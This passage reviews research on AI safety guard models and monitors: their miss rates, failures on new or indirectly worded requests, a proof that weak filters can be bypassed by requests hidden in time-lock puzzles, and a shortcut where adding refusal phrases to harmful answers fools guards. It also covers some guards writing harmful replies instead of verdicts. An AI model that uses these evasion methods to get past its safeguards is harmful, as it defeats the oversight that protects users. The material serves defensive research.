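A separate checker that is good enough for one model may not be good enough for the next. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, tested this on school-level maths word problems. Open Qwen2.5 models of different sizes answered the problems, and GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, judged whether each solution was correct without seeing the right answer. The checker missed 12% of the errors made by the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 55% of those made by the 14-billion-parameter model. The miss rate levelled off among the larger models, with the differences between the 7, 14 and 32 billion versions within the margin of error.

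Rajput and colleagues' explanation is that a stronger model gets the easy problems right, so its remaining mistakes are subtler and more convincing.

A checker with a higher miss rate can still let fewer errors through if the model it checks makes fewer errors. The share of answers that are wrong and accepted is *qβ*, where *q* is the model's error rate and *β* is the checker's miss rate. Suppose a weak model gets 60 problems in 100 wrong and a strong one gets 5 wrong. If the checker misses 12% of the weak model's errors and 55% of the strong model's, it accepts about 7 wrong answers from the weak model and about 3 from the strong one. The strong model is still safer overall, but the checker contributes much less to that safety.

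A stronger checker catches more errors. On harder problems, with the 7-billion-parameter model, GPT-4o mini missed 42% of the errors and GPT-4.1 missed only about 5%. But part of GPT-4.1's advantage came from being stricter. It rejected 46% of all answers when only 39% were wrong, which means it rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

These results carry over to safety classifiers only in part. A checker more or less has to be able to do the mathematics to find a mistake in a proof, but a harmful answer isn't a mistake, and a more capable model may write a weapon recipe that is easier to recognise. The results apply better where judging a text takes expertise, as with advanced chemistry or a subtle flaw in computer code, or where the guarded model can follow disguised language that the checker can't. The study also used a checker that had only been given instructions, whereas a deployed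 classifier would be trained for the task. Repeating it with harmful requests and guarded models of increasing size would be worthwhile.

In one experiment, the researchers kept retraining the 7-billion-parameter model. The checker's own estimate of the errors in the delivered answers stayed near 3%, while the true figure ranged from 14% to 32%. This problem applies to any checker, including a classifier whose flags an operator uses to estimate leaks, because leaks are what the classifier did not flag. Rajput and colleagues recommend regularly checking a small sample by independent means.

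### A theoretical limit on weak filters

*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models no weak filter can work. Its main proof relies on time-lock puzzles, which are messages that anyone can seal quickly but that take a set amount of computing to open. A prompt can look ordinary but conceal a harmful request in such a puzzle. The model has time to open the puzzle and respond. A filter that has to finish much sooner can't open the puzzle or even detect it, so if it lets ordinary prompts through, it lets this one through too.

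The proof assumes that the filter runs significantly faster than the model and has no access to the model's weights or activations, although the filter's builders may experiment with the model beforehand. It also assumes that harmless prompts are varied and that the filter accepts nearly all of them. Time-lock puzzles must be secure, which is a standard kind of assumption in cryptography. Ball and colleagues construct the model specifically for the proof, and they acknowledge that its behaviour may be contrived.

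They also prove stronger versions of this result. If the model and the attacker share a secret key, a prompt filter fails even without the large speed disadvantage. An output filter can fail even with more computing time than the model, if harm is defined in a way that makes it hard to recognise in the text. They point out that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise.

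Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside the model cannot achieve safety, which is right if safety means a guarantee that covers every possible model. They defend their contrived construction by arguing that flaws in cryptography often looked artificial until someone used them, as in the theft of over $60 million from an Ethereum smart contract in 2016. That makes the result worth taking seriously as a warning, but it doesn't give a failure rate for any existing chatbot, since nobody has built one to open hidden puzzles. Nor is the result evidence that alignment training works better, because if a model opens such puzzles and follows the instructions inside, its alignment training has failed too.

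They also criticise the proposal by Bengio and colleagues for a separate, non-agentic checker. They ask why anyone would use the untrusted system at all if the checker has to be as intelligent as the system it guards. One answer is that a very capable checker is practical if it runs only on the few suspicious prompts. But a first stage that uses little compute has to select those prompts, and that stage is again a weak filter.

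### What a checker gives up by looking inside

An activation probe avoids the main assumption in that proof because it reads the model's internals. A model that has decoded a hidden request must hold the result somewhere in its activations. A probe can also benefit when the guarded model becomes more knowledgeable, while a fixed separate checker falls behind. This is probably why such small probes compete with guard models hundreds of times their size.

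However, a probe is not independent of the model it checks, so a jailbreak that shifts the model's own harm signal, as some did with Latent Guard, also causes the probe to fail. A separate classifier works from the text and may classify it differently, although the text classifiers that Karne tested had the same weakness as the probes on answered requests.

A probe works only with the model whose activations it learned from, so a developer has to train and test a new one for each new model. Outsiders usually can't build one, because companies don't give them access to the activations of their best models. A regulator or business customer who wants a checker that the developer doesn't control has to use one that works from the text.

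Developers can get some of the benefits of both a small checker and a separate one by combining a probe with a separate classifier, as Anthropic does in the system that *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes. To save computation, however, that system lets the probe clear most requests on its own, so the classifier never checks a harmful request that both the model and the probe fail to recognize.

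## Guard models on unfamiliar inputs, and what they inherit from other models

A company without access to a model's activations can download a public guard model and run it on the text. Developers report high scores for these guards. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (Qwen team, Alibaba, 2025) gives the largest Qwen3Guard an average F1 of 90.0% on seven English prompt sets. That average uses whichever of two strictness settings did better on each set. With one setting throughout, it would be about 86%, just below a rival guard's 87.0%. A bigger problem is that published prompts can end up in a guard's training data, so a guard that scores well on them may not do as well on unfamiliar ones.

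### Ten guards on known and new prompts

Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten public guard models on 1,445 prompts. Public collections supplied 800 harmful prompts, mostly jailbreaks shared online, and 500 harmless ones from ordinary conversations. The other 145 prompts were new, and a guard was supposed to flag 135 of them. Most of the new prompts were less explicit about their purpose than the ones from public collections.

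The table lists the guards by overall accuracy, from 85.3% down to 38.0%. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns cover known and new prompts together.

| Guard | Accuracy on known prompts | Accuracy on new prompts | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 91.0 | 33.8 | 82.0 | 91.2 |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1 | 41.5 | 78.0 | 91.8 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 8B | 84.8 | 46.9 | 77.1 | 88.0 |
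| ShieldGemma 2B | 66.2 | 27.6 | 44.9 | 94.3 |
| Nemotron Safety 8B | 64.8 | 24.1 | 44.8 | 89.8 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 60.9 | 51.0 | 57.6 | 64.1 |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 5B | 56.2 | 49.7 | 49.9 | 65.7 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 57.5 | 29.7 | 32.2 | 95.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1 | 24.8 | 21.8 | 97.3 |
| Llama Guard 7B (community version) | not given | not given | 4.5 | 99.4 |

Qwen3Guard ranked first on known prompts but scored 57.2 points lower on new ones. Young concludes that buyers should judge a guard mainly by how well it generalises, and highlights Granite Guardian 3.2, whose score fell by only 6.5 points.

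These gaps are hard to compare because 38% of the known prompts were harmless, compared with only 7% of the new ones. A guard that lets almost everything through scores well on harmless prompts, so its accuracy falls on the new set even if it detects harm equally well in both. This explains most of the 26-point gap for Llama Guard 3 8B. Its totals imply that it flagged about 21% or 22% of the known harmful prompts and between 19% and 27% of the new ones. The same calculation for Qwen3Guard gives about 90% of the known harmful prompts and about a third of the new ones, so it did detect harm less well in the new set. Granite Guardian 3.2 was consistent but not very useful, since it flagged roughly half of the harmful prompts in both sets and misclassified a third of the harmless ones.

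The new prompts have weaknesses too. They are few, they use attack styles that Young expected to succeed, and some of their labels are debatable. The published examples include a customer who asks for a late refund because of a death in the family, and a question about which household chemicals should never be mixed. Judging by the error rates, a guard was supposed to flag both. A guard that looks for dangerous content has good reason to allow them, so part of the 57 points is probably disagreement about what counts as harmful.

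### What might explain the results

Young tested whether the wording of the instructions around each prompt could explain the gap. Five guards judged all 1,445 prompts under seven templates. Qwen3Guard's accuracy varied by only one point across the templates. Closing its gap on the new prompts would have raised its overall accuracy by almost six points, so the template is not the cause.

Young suggests that Qwen3Guard may have been trained on some of the known prompts, but acknowledges that the evidence can't prove this. The guard may equally have learned the style of public jailbreaks without training on these particular ones.

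In two families, the smaller guard had the higher overall accuracy. Llama Guard 3 1B scored 59.9% and the 8B version 48.4%, while ShieldGemma 2B scored 62.4% and the 9B version 54.7%. Young suggests that larger guards memorise more of their training data, but no experiment tests this. A simpler explanation for the Llama Guard result is that the 1B version flagged far more prompts, both harmful and harmless, and about two thirds of the test prompts were harmful. Averaging the accuracy on harmful prompts with the accuracy on harmless ones gives 60.9% for the 1B version and 59.6% for the 8B version.

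ShieldGemma provides stronger evidence for the smaller guard, because its 2B and 9B versions treated harmless prompts about equally. However, the 2B version's accuracy ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% depending on the template, and Young did not vary the template for the 9B version. In the Qwen team's own tests, average F1 rose slightly with size, from 88.1% for the smallest guard to 90.0% for the largest. These results are therefore not good evidence that a smaller guard is safer.

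### Guards that answered the prompt

The guard model Nemotron Safety wrote a reply instead of a verdict in 13.6% of its outputs, and Granite Guardian 3.2 did so in 11.1%. According to Young, some of these replies were harmful, including manipulation scripts and complete disinformation articles. Others were mild, such as a spoof news story claiming that coffee makes people immortal. The percentages come from an automatic search for long, conversational outputs, of which Young checked only a sample by hand.

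Young warns that such a guard itself becomes a source of harmful text. Users don't normally see the guard's output, though, because software only searches it for a verdict. The more likely danger is that the software finds no verdict and lets the request through. An operator can prevent this by blocking anything without a clear verdict, or by reading the score from the probability of the guard's first word, as *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes for Meta's original guard.

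This probably happens because these guards started as general assistants and some prompts bring back the old behaviour, though Young did not test this explanation. Inan and colleagues had similarly warned that Llama Guard might produce unsafe text if used as a chatbot, because they had trained it to classify and had not given it safety training for chat.

### How a guard inherits habits

To build a guard model, developers commonly start from a pretrained language model, collect example prompts and answers, label them as harmful or harmless, and train the model to reproduce the labels. At each step, the guard can inherit a weakness of the models it will later check.

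Most of a guard model's knowledge comes from its base model. Meta trained Llama Guard from Llama 2 7B on only about 10,500 examples, and Inan and colleagues warn that its common-sense knowledge is limited by its training data, most of which is in English. If Llama Guard checks a Llama 2 chatbot, both will have trouble with any subject or language that Llama 2 learned badly. The Qwen team started from versions of Qwen3 that already had instruction training, so Qwen3Guard may also inherit notions of harm from alignment training. Anthropic's researchers suspected that such notions made their own classifiers worse.

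In *WildGuard*, Rao, Han and colleagues (2024) built their guard from Mistral 7B. They tried several base models and found little difference in accuracy, which suggests that the training data matter more. But guards with similar accuracy can still make different errors, and they did not report whether guards with different bases missed the same prompts.

A guard model learns to tell harmful answers from safe ones using the example answers in its training data. For Llama Guard, Meta took prompts that people had written to provoke an Anthropic model and had an internal Llama model write a mixture of compliant and refusing answers. For WildGuard, Rao and colleagues asked eight models either to comply or to refuse. The eight included GPT-3.5, Llama 3 8B Instruct and three Dolphin models, which lack the usual safety training. Aligned models rarely write unsafe answers, so the Qwen team used base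 models for those. A guard trained this way can learn to recognise the style of the models that refuse, instead of harm.

Finally, the examples have to be labelled. Meta's red team labelled them for Llama Guard, so no language model's judgement entered at this step. Rao and colleagues used GPT-4 for most of WildGuard's labels and compared a sample of 500 with the majority vote of human annotators. GPT-4's harmfulness labels matched the vote on 92% of prompts and 82% of answers. The annotators also disagreed with each other fairly often, so the remaining 18% of answers are not all GPT-4's mistakes. But if GPT-4 consistently overlooks some kind of harm, WildGuard learns to overlook it too.

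Rao and colleagues used OpenAI's moderation service to label a small set of prompts from real users. On their own human-labelled test, the service scored an F1 of only 12.1% on prompts. Training on these prompts still helped, because WildGuard's F1 on ToxicChat fell by 10.3 points without them.

A guard can also influence the labels used to train later guards. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a paper describing a safety dataset, used three language models to label answers, and its developers chose them partly because their verdicts agreed with WildGuard's. Through WildGuard, GPT-4's judgements therefore influenced a dataset that GPT-4 did not label. *GuardReasoner* (2025) lists other links between models. Nvidia built its first Aegis guard by further training Llama Guard, and GPT-4 produced the training data for HarmBench, a Llama-based classifier.

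A guard can outperform the model that labelled its training data. On deliberately deceptive prompts in the human-labelled test, WildGuard scored 85.5% and GPT-4 scored 81.6%. Training on many examples tends to average out a labeller's random errors but preserves its systematic ones.

### A shortcut learned from refusals

*When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) traces guard models' errors to a pattern in their training data, where refusals of harmful prompts are almost always labelled harmless. In WildGuardMix, which was used to train WildGuard, all 10,651 such refusals are labelled harmless. In GR-Train, which was used to train the GuardReasoner guards, 114 of 19,750 (0.58%) are labelled harmful. Most of the harmless answers were refusals written by aligned models, and most of the harmful ones came from models without alignment training.

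A guard trained on such data can score well by treating refusal language as a sign of safety. To test for this, Feng and colleagues added three stock refusal phrases, one at a time, to harmful answers and left the harmful content unchanged. They tested nine guards from six families. As a control, they also added three phrases that were not refusals. The failure rate is the share of all harmful answers that a guard originally flagged but passed after at least one phrase was added. The table gives the results, in percent, for 282 harmful answers from WildGuard's test set.

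| Guard | Training data | Failures with a refusal phrase | Failures with another phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard 7B | WildGuardMix | 37.7 | 0.7 |
| GuardReasoner 1B | GR-Train | 21.7 | 5.0 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | GR-Train | 16.0 | 5.7 |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | undisclosed | 18.1 | 4.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | undisclosed | 6.4 | 4.3 |
| Qwen3Guard 0.6B | undisclosed | 8.9 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | undisclosed | 6.0 | 3.9 |
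| Llama Nemotron Safety Guard V2 8B | Aegis2.0 | 5.6 | 5.3 |
| Nemotron Content Safety Reasoning 4B | derived from Aegis2.0 | 4.9 | 3.6 |

WildGuard originally flagged 67.4% of the harmful answers, so refusal phrases could undo more than half of its correct verdicts. For the larger Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard, the difference from the control is only about two points, or six answers. Refusal phrases had more effect on Llama Guard 3 8B in a second dataset, where failure rates reached 23.9%, but Feng and colleagues give no control figures for that dataset. The smaller guard in a family was generally more vulnerable, which is another reason to doubt that small guards generalise better.

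The two guards trained on Aegis2.0 data were barely affected. That dataset includes 5,200 extra safe answers that do more than refuse, for example by explaining the danger or offering an alternative. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because these guards differ from the others in other ways too. Training the same guard with and without the extra answers would show whether they made the difference. Gemma 2 27B, an aligned model, wrote the extra answers, so more varied data from an aligned model may be enough to avoid the shortcut.

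Feng and colleagues also propose a way to repair a guard without retraining all of it. Using about 300 examples in which a refusal phrase changed the verdict, they look for the internal components responsible for the shortcut and permanently switch them off. This disabled between 0.7% and 8.6% of the components in each of the seven guards they repaired. The average failure rate fell from 16.39% to 3.44%, and from 17.00% to 4.00% on a dataset they had not used for the repair. The guards' average F1 on unaltered answers hardly changed.

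However, the repaired guards flagged more harmful answers while their F1 stayed about the same, which implies more false alarms, so some of the improvement may come from greater strictness. The repair also requires someone to have found the shortcut first.

This shortcut can give a guard the same blind spot as the model it checks. A model with alignment training is likely to include refusals in its answers. If an answer includes a refusal but still provides the harmful content, the model's training has failed, and a guard that relies on the refusal wording fails on the same answer.

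### What "independently built" would have to mean

A guard's independence depends on which model it checks. The guard could differ from that model in its base model, its training examples, the source of its labels, its developer or the kind of input it receives. The table compares three guards on the first four.

| Guard | Guarded model | Base model | Example answers | Labels | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
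| Llama Guard | Llama 2 | same | from a Llama model | people at Meta | same |
| Llama Guard | GPT-4 | different | from a Llama model | people at Meta | different |
| WildGuard | Mistral 7B Instruct | same family | partly from that model | mostly GPT-4 | different |
| WildGuard | GPT-4 | different | partly from GPT-4 | mostly GPT-4 | different |
| Qwen3Guard | Qwen3 | same | partly from Qwen3 | mostly Qwen models | same |
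| Qwen3Guard | GPT-4 | different | mostly from other models | mostly Qwen models | different |

All three guards fail the last condition, having a different kind of input, because they judge the same text that the guarded model reads or writes. A checker that met this condition might use an account's history, for example. Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard meet the other four conditions fairly well when they check another company's model, but Qwen3Guard meets none of the four in full when it checks Qwen3.

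The original Llama Guard's labels are the most independent of the three, but that is of little use if the guard misses most attacks. On the deceptive prompts in WildGuard's test, Llama Guard's F1 was 32.6%, compared with 85.5% for WildGuard. WildGuard's developers made the test, which favours their model, but the gap is large. Human labels are also expensive. Meta's team labelled 13,997 examples, while the Qwen team assembled 1.19 million by using language models for most of the labelling.

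Guards from different developers can still miss the same harmful prompts. In Young's test, 291 prompts got past at least seven of the ten guards. A simple calculation predicts about 140 such prompts if each guard misses harmful prompts at its own rate, independently of the others. Part of the excess may come from debatable labels or from prompts that are hard for any checker.

An experiment by Rao and colleagues comes closer to testing whether a guard and a model fail together. Without a guard or safety training, the open model Tulu 2 answered 79.8% of 2,000 harmful jailbreak prompts. Putting WildGuard in front of it lowered the share to 2.4%, safety training alone lowered it to 2.3%, and the two together lowered it to 0.7%. WildGuard refused one of 250 harmless prompts, and the safety-trained model refused three.

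WildGuard stopped about 97% of the harmful requests that the original Tulu 2 answered, but only about 70% of those that the safety-trained version answered. The other four guards also stopped a smaller share once the model had safety training; Llama Guard 2's share fell from about 33% to 17%. The requests that get past safety training are therefore probably harder for any guard that reads the text. Shared data could also explain some of WildGuard's drop, because the same procedure produced jailbreaks for training both WildGuard and the safety-trained Tulu 2.

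## Seven monitors tested on the requests a model answers

The finding that WildGuard performs worse behind a safety-trained model came from one model and one set of jailbreaks. *Recall Is Not Protection* (Karne, 2026) looked for the same pattern in harmful requests without jailbreaks. Karne gave Google's Gemma 3 27B each of 714 requests eight times and checked which requests each monitor flagged. The monitors are safety classifiers that process only the prompt. A simple activation probe flagged 89% of the requests that Gemma refused every time, but only 57% of those it answered at least once. WildGuard, the best of the monitors at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, flagged 94% and 72%, respectively.

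That first version of the study did not identify the cause. For the September 2026 version, Karne used a newer model, reworded every request and concluded that the guarded model and its monitors both treat blunt wording as a sign of harm.

### The same request in three wordings

The 714 requests came from three public collections. Claude Opus 5 produced indirect, neutral and blunt versions of each request, keeping the original text as the version it already matched. Two Claude models then scored how explicit each version was, from 1 to 10. Karne kept a request only if the scores rose by at least two points at each step from indirect to blunt and both judges agreed that all three versions asked for the same thing. This left 647 requests, whose indirect, neutral and blunt versions had average scores of 3.3, 6.2 and 9.1 respectively.

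Only 14 of the 647 original wordings were indirect, while 335 were blunt. Developers often test guards on collections like these, so a high score mostly reflects how well a guard detects requests that state their purpose openly. The study also lost 29 requests, mostly about biology, because Claude refused to reword them. It therefore provides little evidence about biological weapons, where developers have put the most work into their classifiers.

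The guarded model was Gemma 4 31B, again with eight replies per request. It answered 12 of the 647 requests when they were worded bluntly, 71 when they were worded neutrally and 340 when they were worded indirectly. For 344 requests, it refused the blunt wording but answered a softer one.

Two people checked samples of the data without seeing the models' labels. In 100 cases, one judged that the three versions asked for the same thing 97% of the time, and the other 100%. They picked the indirect version as the least explicit in 88% and 83% of cases. They reproduced the full order in only 38% and 33%, where guessing would give 17%, so the difference between neutral and blunt wording is much less certain. They also counted more replies as compliant than the judging model did, which suggests that 340 is an underestimate. They then checked 200 of Gemma's answers to the 344 requests whose refusal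 depended on wording. One person labelled 198 of these answers and rated them all harmful, and the other rated 194 of the 200 harmful.

### What the monitors caught

Karne tested four guard models, two probes trained on Gemma's activations, and a version of Latent Guard. Each monitor used a threshold that flagged 1% of harmless chatbot prompts. The table gives the results for indirect wording. The correlations and some of the percentages are calculated from Karne's figures. A correlation of 0 would mean that a monitor's misses were unrelated to whether Gemma answered.

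| Monitor | All 647 requests flagged (%) | Refused requests flagged (%) | Answered requests flagged (%) | Correlation of misses with answers | Missed, of the 344 that depended on wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 15 | 26 | 4 | 0.31 | 321 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 40 | 55 | 26 | 0.29 | 245 |
| WildGuard 7B | 54 | 63 | 46 | 0.16 | 177 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 59 | 63 | 55 | 0.07 | 153 |
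| Linear probe | 43 | 67 | 21 | 0.47 | 270 |
| Attention probe | 45 | 70 | 22 | 0.49 | 259 |
| Latent Guard | 44 | 66 | 24 | 0.42 | 261 |

Every monitor flagged refused requests at a higher rate than answered ones. Among the guard models, the ratio of the two rates ranged from 1.1 for gpt-oss-safeguard to 6.4 for Llama Guard 3.

Llama Guard 3's main problem is that it flags so little, although the ratio makes it look like the clearest case of a monitor that fails on the same requests as Gemma. It missed 326 of the 340 answered requests, and it would still have missed about 290 if its misses had been unrelated to Gemma's answers. The attention probe missed about 265, compared with about 187 if its misses had been unrelated. Shared failure therefore adds about 78 misses for the probe and about 36 for Llama Guard 3. One would expect a larger effect for the probe because it works on Gemma's own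 activations.

At the other end, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 152 answered requests, compared with about 140 if its misses were unrelated to the answers. A gap of that size is close to what chance could produce. When Karne repeated the test with Qwen3-32B as the guarded model, the ratio for gpt-oss-safeguard was 1.0, while Llama Guard 3's was 3.4. So the blind spot is large for some monitors and barely visible for the biggest guard model. (The 153 in the last column is also slightly uncertain. It is 162 in a test of different thresholds, probably because this guard's verdict changed between runs on 17% to 25% of requests.)

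These counts depend heavily on each monitor's threshold. WildGuard missed 39 of the 344 requests with a threshold that flagged 10% of harmless prompts, and 298 with one that flagged 0.1%. When Karne set the 1% threshold on prompts from another chatbot collection, the four guard models missed between 258 and 330.

Counting blocked prompts can rank two safeguards in the wrong order. When Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked Llama 2, one activation probe blocked 514 of 800 attack prompts but hardly changed which ones produced harmful answers. The correlation between the outcomes with and without the probe was 0.965. A simple statistical filter blocked 295 prompts but changed the outcomes much more, with a correlation of 0.520.

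### The model's refusals against the guards' flags

The same figures allow a rough comparison between alignment training and the guard models. When the requests were worded indirectly, Gemma declined to help with 307 of the 647, or 47%. The guard models flagged 15%, 40%, 54% and 59% of the same 647, so two did better than the alignment training and two did worse.

This is calculated from Karne's results, and the comparison isn't matched. Nobody measured how many of the harmless prompts Gemma refuses, so its false positive rate could be well above or below the guards' 1%. The scoring also put Gemma at a disadvantage, because one compliant reply out of eight was enough to count as answering, while each guard was scored on a single verdict. But the human checks suggest that Gemma complied more often than the judging model recorded.

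The result also depends on which language model the guards are compared with. Qwen3-32B answered at least 482 of the indirect requests, so it declined at most 26%, and three of the four guard models flagged a larger share. The claim that guards are more reliable than alignment training therefore holds for most of these guards when compared with Qwen, but the comparison with Gemma is about even.

These results better support the added-protection version of the claim. Gemma alone answered 340 indirect requests. With gpt-oss-safeguard in front of it, 152 would have got through, less than half as many. Llama Guard 3 would have let 326 through, and a reduction of 14 hardly justifies running a second model.

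All the requests were single messages in English, and none of the monitors saw Gemma's answers. A classifier that reads the whole exchange, like the one Anthropic now uses, might catch an answer that is plainly harmful even though the request was not, but Karne did not test one.

### Why the model and its monitors fail together

The safeguards fail together partly because some requests are easier to get answered than others. On Vicuna, pairs of safeguards other than the guard model had an average correlation of 0.585. When Alotaibi and Ahmed accounted for how often each request had succeeded with no safeguard present, this fell by 71%, to 0.171. They had expected the safeguards to fail together because they all protect the same network, but found that their data could be explained without this. On Llama 2, which refuses far more readily, the same adjustment removed only 34% of the correlation.

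Karne's comparison between refused and answered requests has a similar weakness, because the two groups contain different requests. Perhaps Gemma answers the milder ones, and the guards reasonably let them pass. To check this, Karne split the requests into eight kinds of harm. Taken together, the four guard models flagged refused requests more often than answered ones in every category, with ratios from 1.13 to 1.88. This only partly addresses the problem, because severity can still vary within a category.

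The rewording is better evidence because it changes the text but not the request. All the monitors flagged fewer requests, and Gemma refused fewer, as the wording became less explicit. Length doesn't explain this, because the indirect versions were the longest and the neutral ones the shortest.

The networks' internal signals followed the same pattern. Karne measured the harm signal that Latent Guard uses, in standard deviations of its value on harmless prompts. The threshold for a flag was 2.1. Indirect requests that Gemma refused averaged 3.1, and those it answered averaged 1.2. For the 344 requests whose refusal depended on wording, the signal fell by 3.8 between the blunt version and the softest version that Gemma answered. The harm signal in Qwen3Guard, a separate network, fell by 2.1 for the same requests.

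Karne then tried to change Qwen3Guard's verdicts without changing the text. Let *e* be the average direction in which the guard's activations move when a request goes from indirect to blunt wording, scaled to length 1, and let *s* be the average distance they move. Using half of the requests to find *e* and *s*, Karne took the answered requests in the other half, in indirect wording, and replaced their activations *h* with

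*h* + *αse*.

At *α* = 1 this is one full step from indirect to blunt. The table gives the percentage of these requests that the guard flagged.

| Size of the push, *α* | Explicitness direction | The same with the harm signal removed | Direction learned from harmless requests | Random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 26 | 26 | 26 | 26 |
| 0.2 | 57 | 40 | 47 | 28 |
| 0.5 | 91 | 57 | 70 | 28 |
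| 1 | 100 | 85 | 96 | 26 |

A push of half a step made the guard flag almost everything, while a random push of the same size did nothing. For the fourth column, Karne computed the direction from 450 harmless prompts rewritten at the same three levels, so it contained no information about harmful content. This direction worked nearly as well, so the guard had evidently learned to respond to bluntness itself.

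The experiment covers one guard model, and Karne says it is consistent with the explanation but does not prove it. The guard could also store information about harm in directions other than the one the experiment removed.

There is some reason for a guard to respond to bluntness. In ordinary traffic, a person who announces a harmful aim is more likely to have one, and many indirect requests come from novelists and students. A guard limited to flagging 1% of harmless prompts also has to be lenient towards some kinds of request. But Karne's retraining experiments suggest that it could be less lenient towards indirect harmful requests without flagging more harmless ones.

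### Adding a second monitor

Running two monitors and blocking whatever either one flags was little better than loosening the threshold on one. Karne tried all 21 pairs. The best pair, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed 108 of the 344 requests, down from 153, but also flagged 1.8% of harmless prompts. With its threshold loosened to flag about 2% of harmless prompts, gpt-oss-safeguard missed 112 by itself.

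When Karne tightened both thresholds so that the pair flagged no more than 1% of harmless prompts, the pair missed 163 harmful ones. No other pair did better, and no pair beat gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

Karne blames this on the monitors missing the same kind of requests, but judging by the figures, the larger problem is that every monitor is weak on these requests, and sharing a 1% limit on false positives makes each of them weaker. For each pair, Karne calculated how many of the 344 requests would get through if the two monitors' misses were unrelated. The actual number was between 3 lower and 23 higher than predicted, and for the best pair it was 163 against a prediction of 149. So even two monitors with unrelated misses would have done little better.

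Combining scores worked better than combining verdicts for WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard. When Karne averaged the two monitors' rankings of each prompt, the pair missed 133 prompts at the same 1% limit. This is an improvement over one monitor, but a modest one given that it requires running two. The same method made every pair with Llama Guard 3 worse, because its poor rankings weakened the combined ranking.

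Attacks on combined safeguards had similar results. Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked four pairs of safeguards on Vicuna, and no pair let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone. Six safeguards together, without the guard model, reduced successful attacks to 57%, compared with 65% for the best of the six alone.

A second checker helps more if it works differently from the first. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested checkers for AI agents, which are models that take actions such as running commands or editing databases. The checkers had to stop 560 dangerous actions. Two language models each missed 10.5% of the actions, and 5.2% got past both, nearly five times the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent. A list of 174 fixed text-matching rules missed 13.4%, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and one of the language models, which is about what would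 be expected if their misses were independent.

Yang expresses this as the number of independent layers that a set of checkers is worth. If *P* is the share of dangerous actions that all the checkers miss and *g* is the geometric mean of their individual miss rates, then

*n* = ln *P* / ln *g*.

*n* is ln 0.052 / ln 0.105, or about 1.3, for the two language models and about 2.1 for the rules and a language model. When Yang also counted referrals to a human as misses, *n* was between 1.2 and 1.4 layers for pairs of language models and between 1.9 and 2.1 for the rules with one language model.

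A checker's individual accuracy was a poor guide to what it added to the other checkers. Yang extended the rules with a set for cloud computing, which cut the rules' miss rate by a fifth, but the new set caught nothing that all the language models had missed.

These results apply only loosely to chatbots. A dangerous command often contains recognisable text, such as an instruction to delete a database, whereas a harmful question can take almost any form. Also, nobody was trying to evade the rules in these tests, and an attacker who knows a fixed list of rules can avoid it. Even without an attacker, the rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in a collection from outside the project.

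### Training a guard to look past the wording

If a guard has learned to rely on bluntness, training it on examples where bluntness doesn't indicate whether a request is harmful should reduce that reliance. Karne further trained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and kept 197 for testing. Karne set a new threshold for each version of the guard so that it flagged 1% of ordinary harmless prompts. In the table, "harm words" are words like "kill" in a harmless question about stopping a computer program. All figures are percentages.

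| Added training data | Answered indirect requests flagged | Wording-dependent requests missed | Harmless indirect prompts flagged | Harmless prompts with harm words flagged | Harmful prompts flagged, 24 other test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24 | 78 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 44 |
| Harmful requests in their original wording | 42 | 57 | 0.2 | 13.7 | 46 |
| Harmful requests in three wordings | 98 | 0 | 16.1 | 11.2 | 64 |
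| Harmful and harmless requests in three wordings | 89 | 6 | 1.1 | 9.4 | 55 |
| The same, plus harmless requests with harm words and a penalty for changing harmless scores | 88 | 8 | 1.1 | 4.8 | 52 |

The second and third versions also trained on ordinary harmless prompts. Training on harmful requests in all three wordings almost eliminated the misses, but the guard then flagged 16% of indirectly worded harmless prompts. All the reworded text in its training data was labelled harmful, so it learned to treat indirect wording as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three wordings removed most of these false positives, and the guard still flagged 89% of the answered requests, up from 24%.

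Loosening the original guard's threshold would not have achieved the same result. Even at a threshold that flagged 10% of ordinary harmless prompts, the guard caught only 68% of the requests the model answered.

The main drawback is that false alarms on harmless prompts containing harm words rose from 0.4% to 9.4%. Training on the original requests alone raised the rate even more, so the rewording isn't responsible. The last version in the table halved these false alarms but caught 23% of harmful prompts that use persuasion, down from 36%.

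Adding harmless prompts that look suspicious to the training data, an obvious way to reduce false alarms, made the guard much worse. Karne combined 1,350 such prompts from OR-Bench, a public collection, with the harmful requests in their original wording. After this training, the guard flagged only 4% of the answered requests, far fewer than before any training. The OR-Bench prompts are mostly indirect, and the guard apparently learned that indirect text is safe. Feng and colleagues had found the same kind of error in guards that treated refusal phrases as a sign of safety. In both cases, one style of writing appeared almost entirely under one label.

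The rise to 89% probably overstates how well the repair would work elsewhere. The same model reworded the training and test requests under the same instructions, so the guard may partly have learned that model's way of rewording requests. The 24 other test sets are a better guide, and recall on them rose from 44% to 55%. Most of that gain came from particular kinds of prompt. Recall rose from 8% to 36% on persuasion prompts, but only from 68% to 69% on a group of adversarial prompts.

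The method also worked on Llama Guard 3, but with more false positives. Training on both harmful and harmless requests in three wordings raised its recall on answered requests from 5% to about 90%, but it then flagged 30% of harmless prompts containing harm words. The version with the extra harmless requests and the penalty reduced this to 13%.

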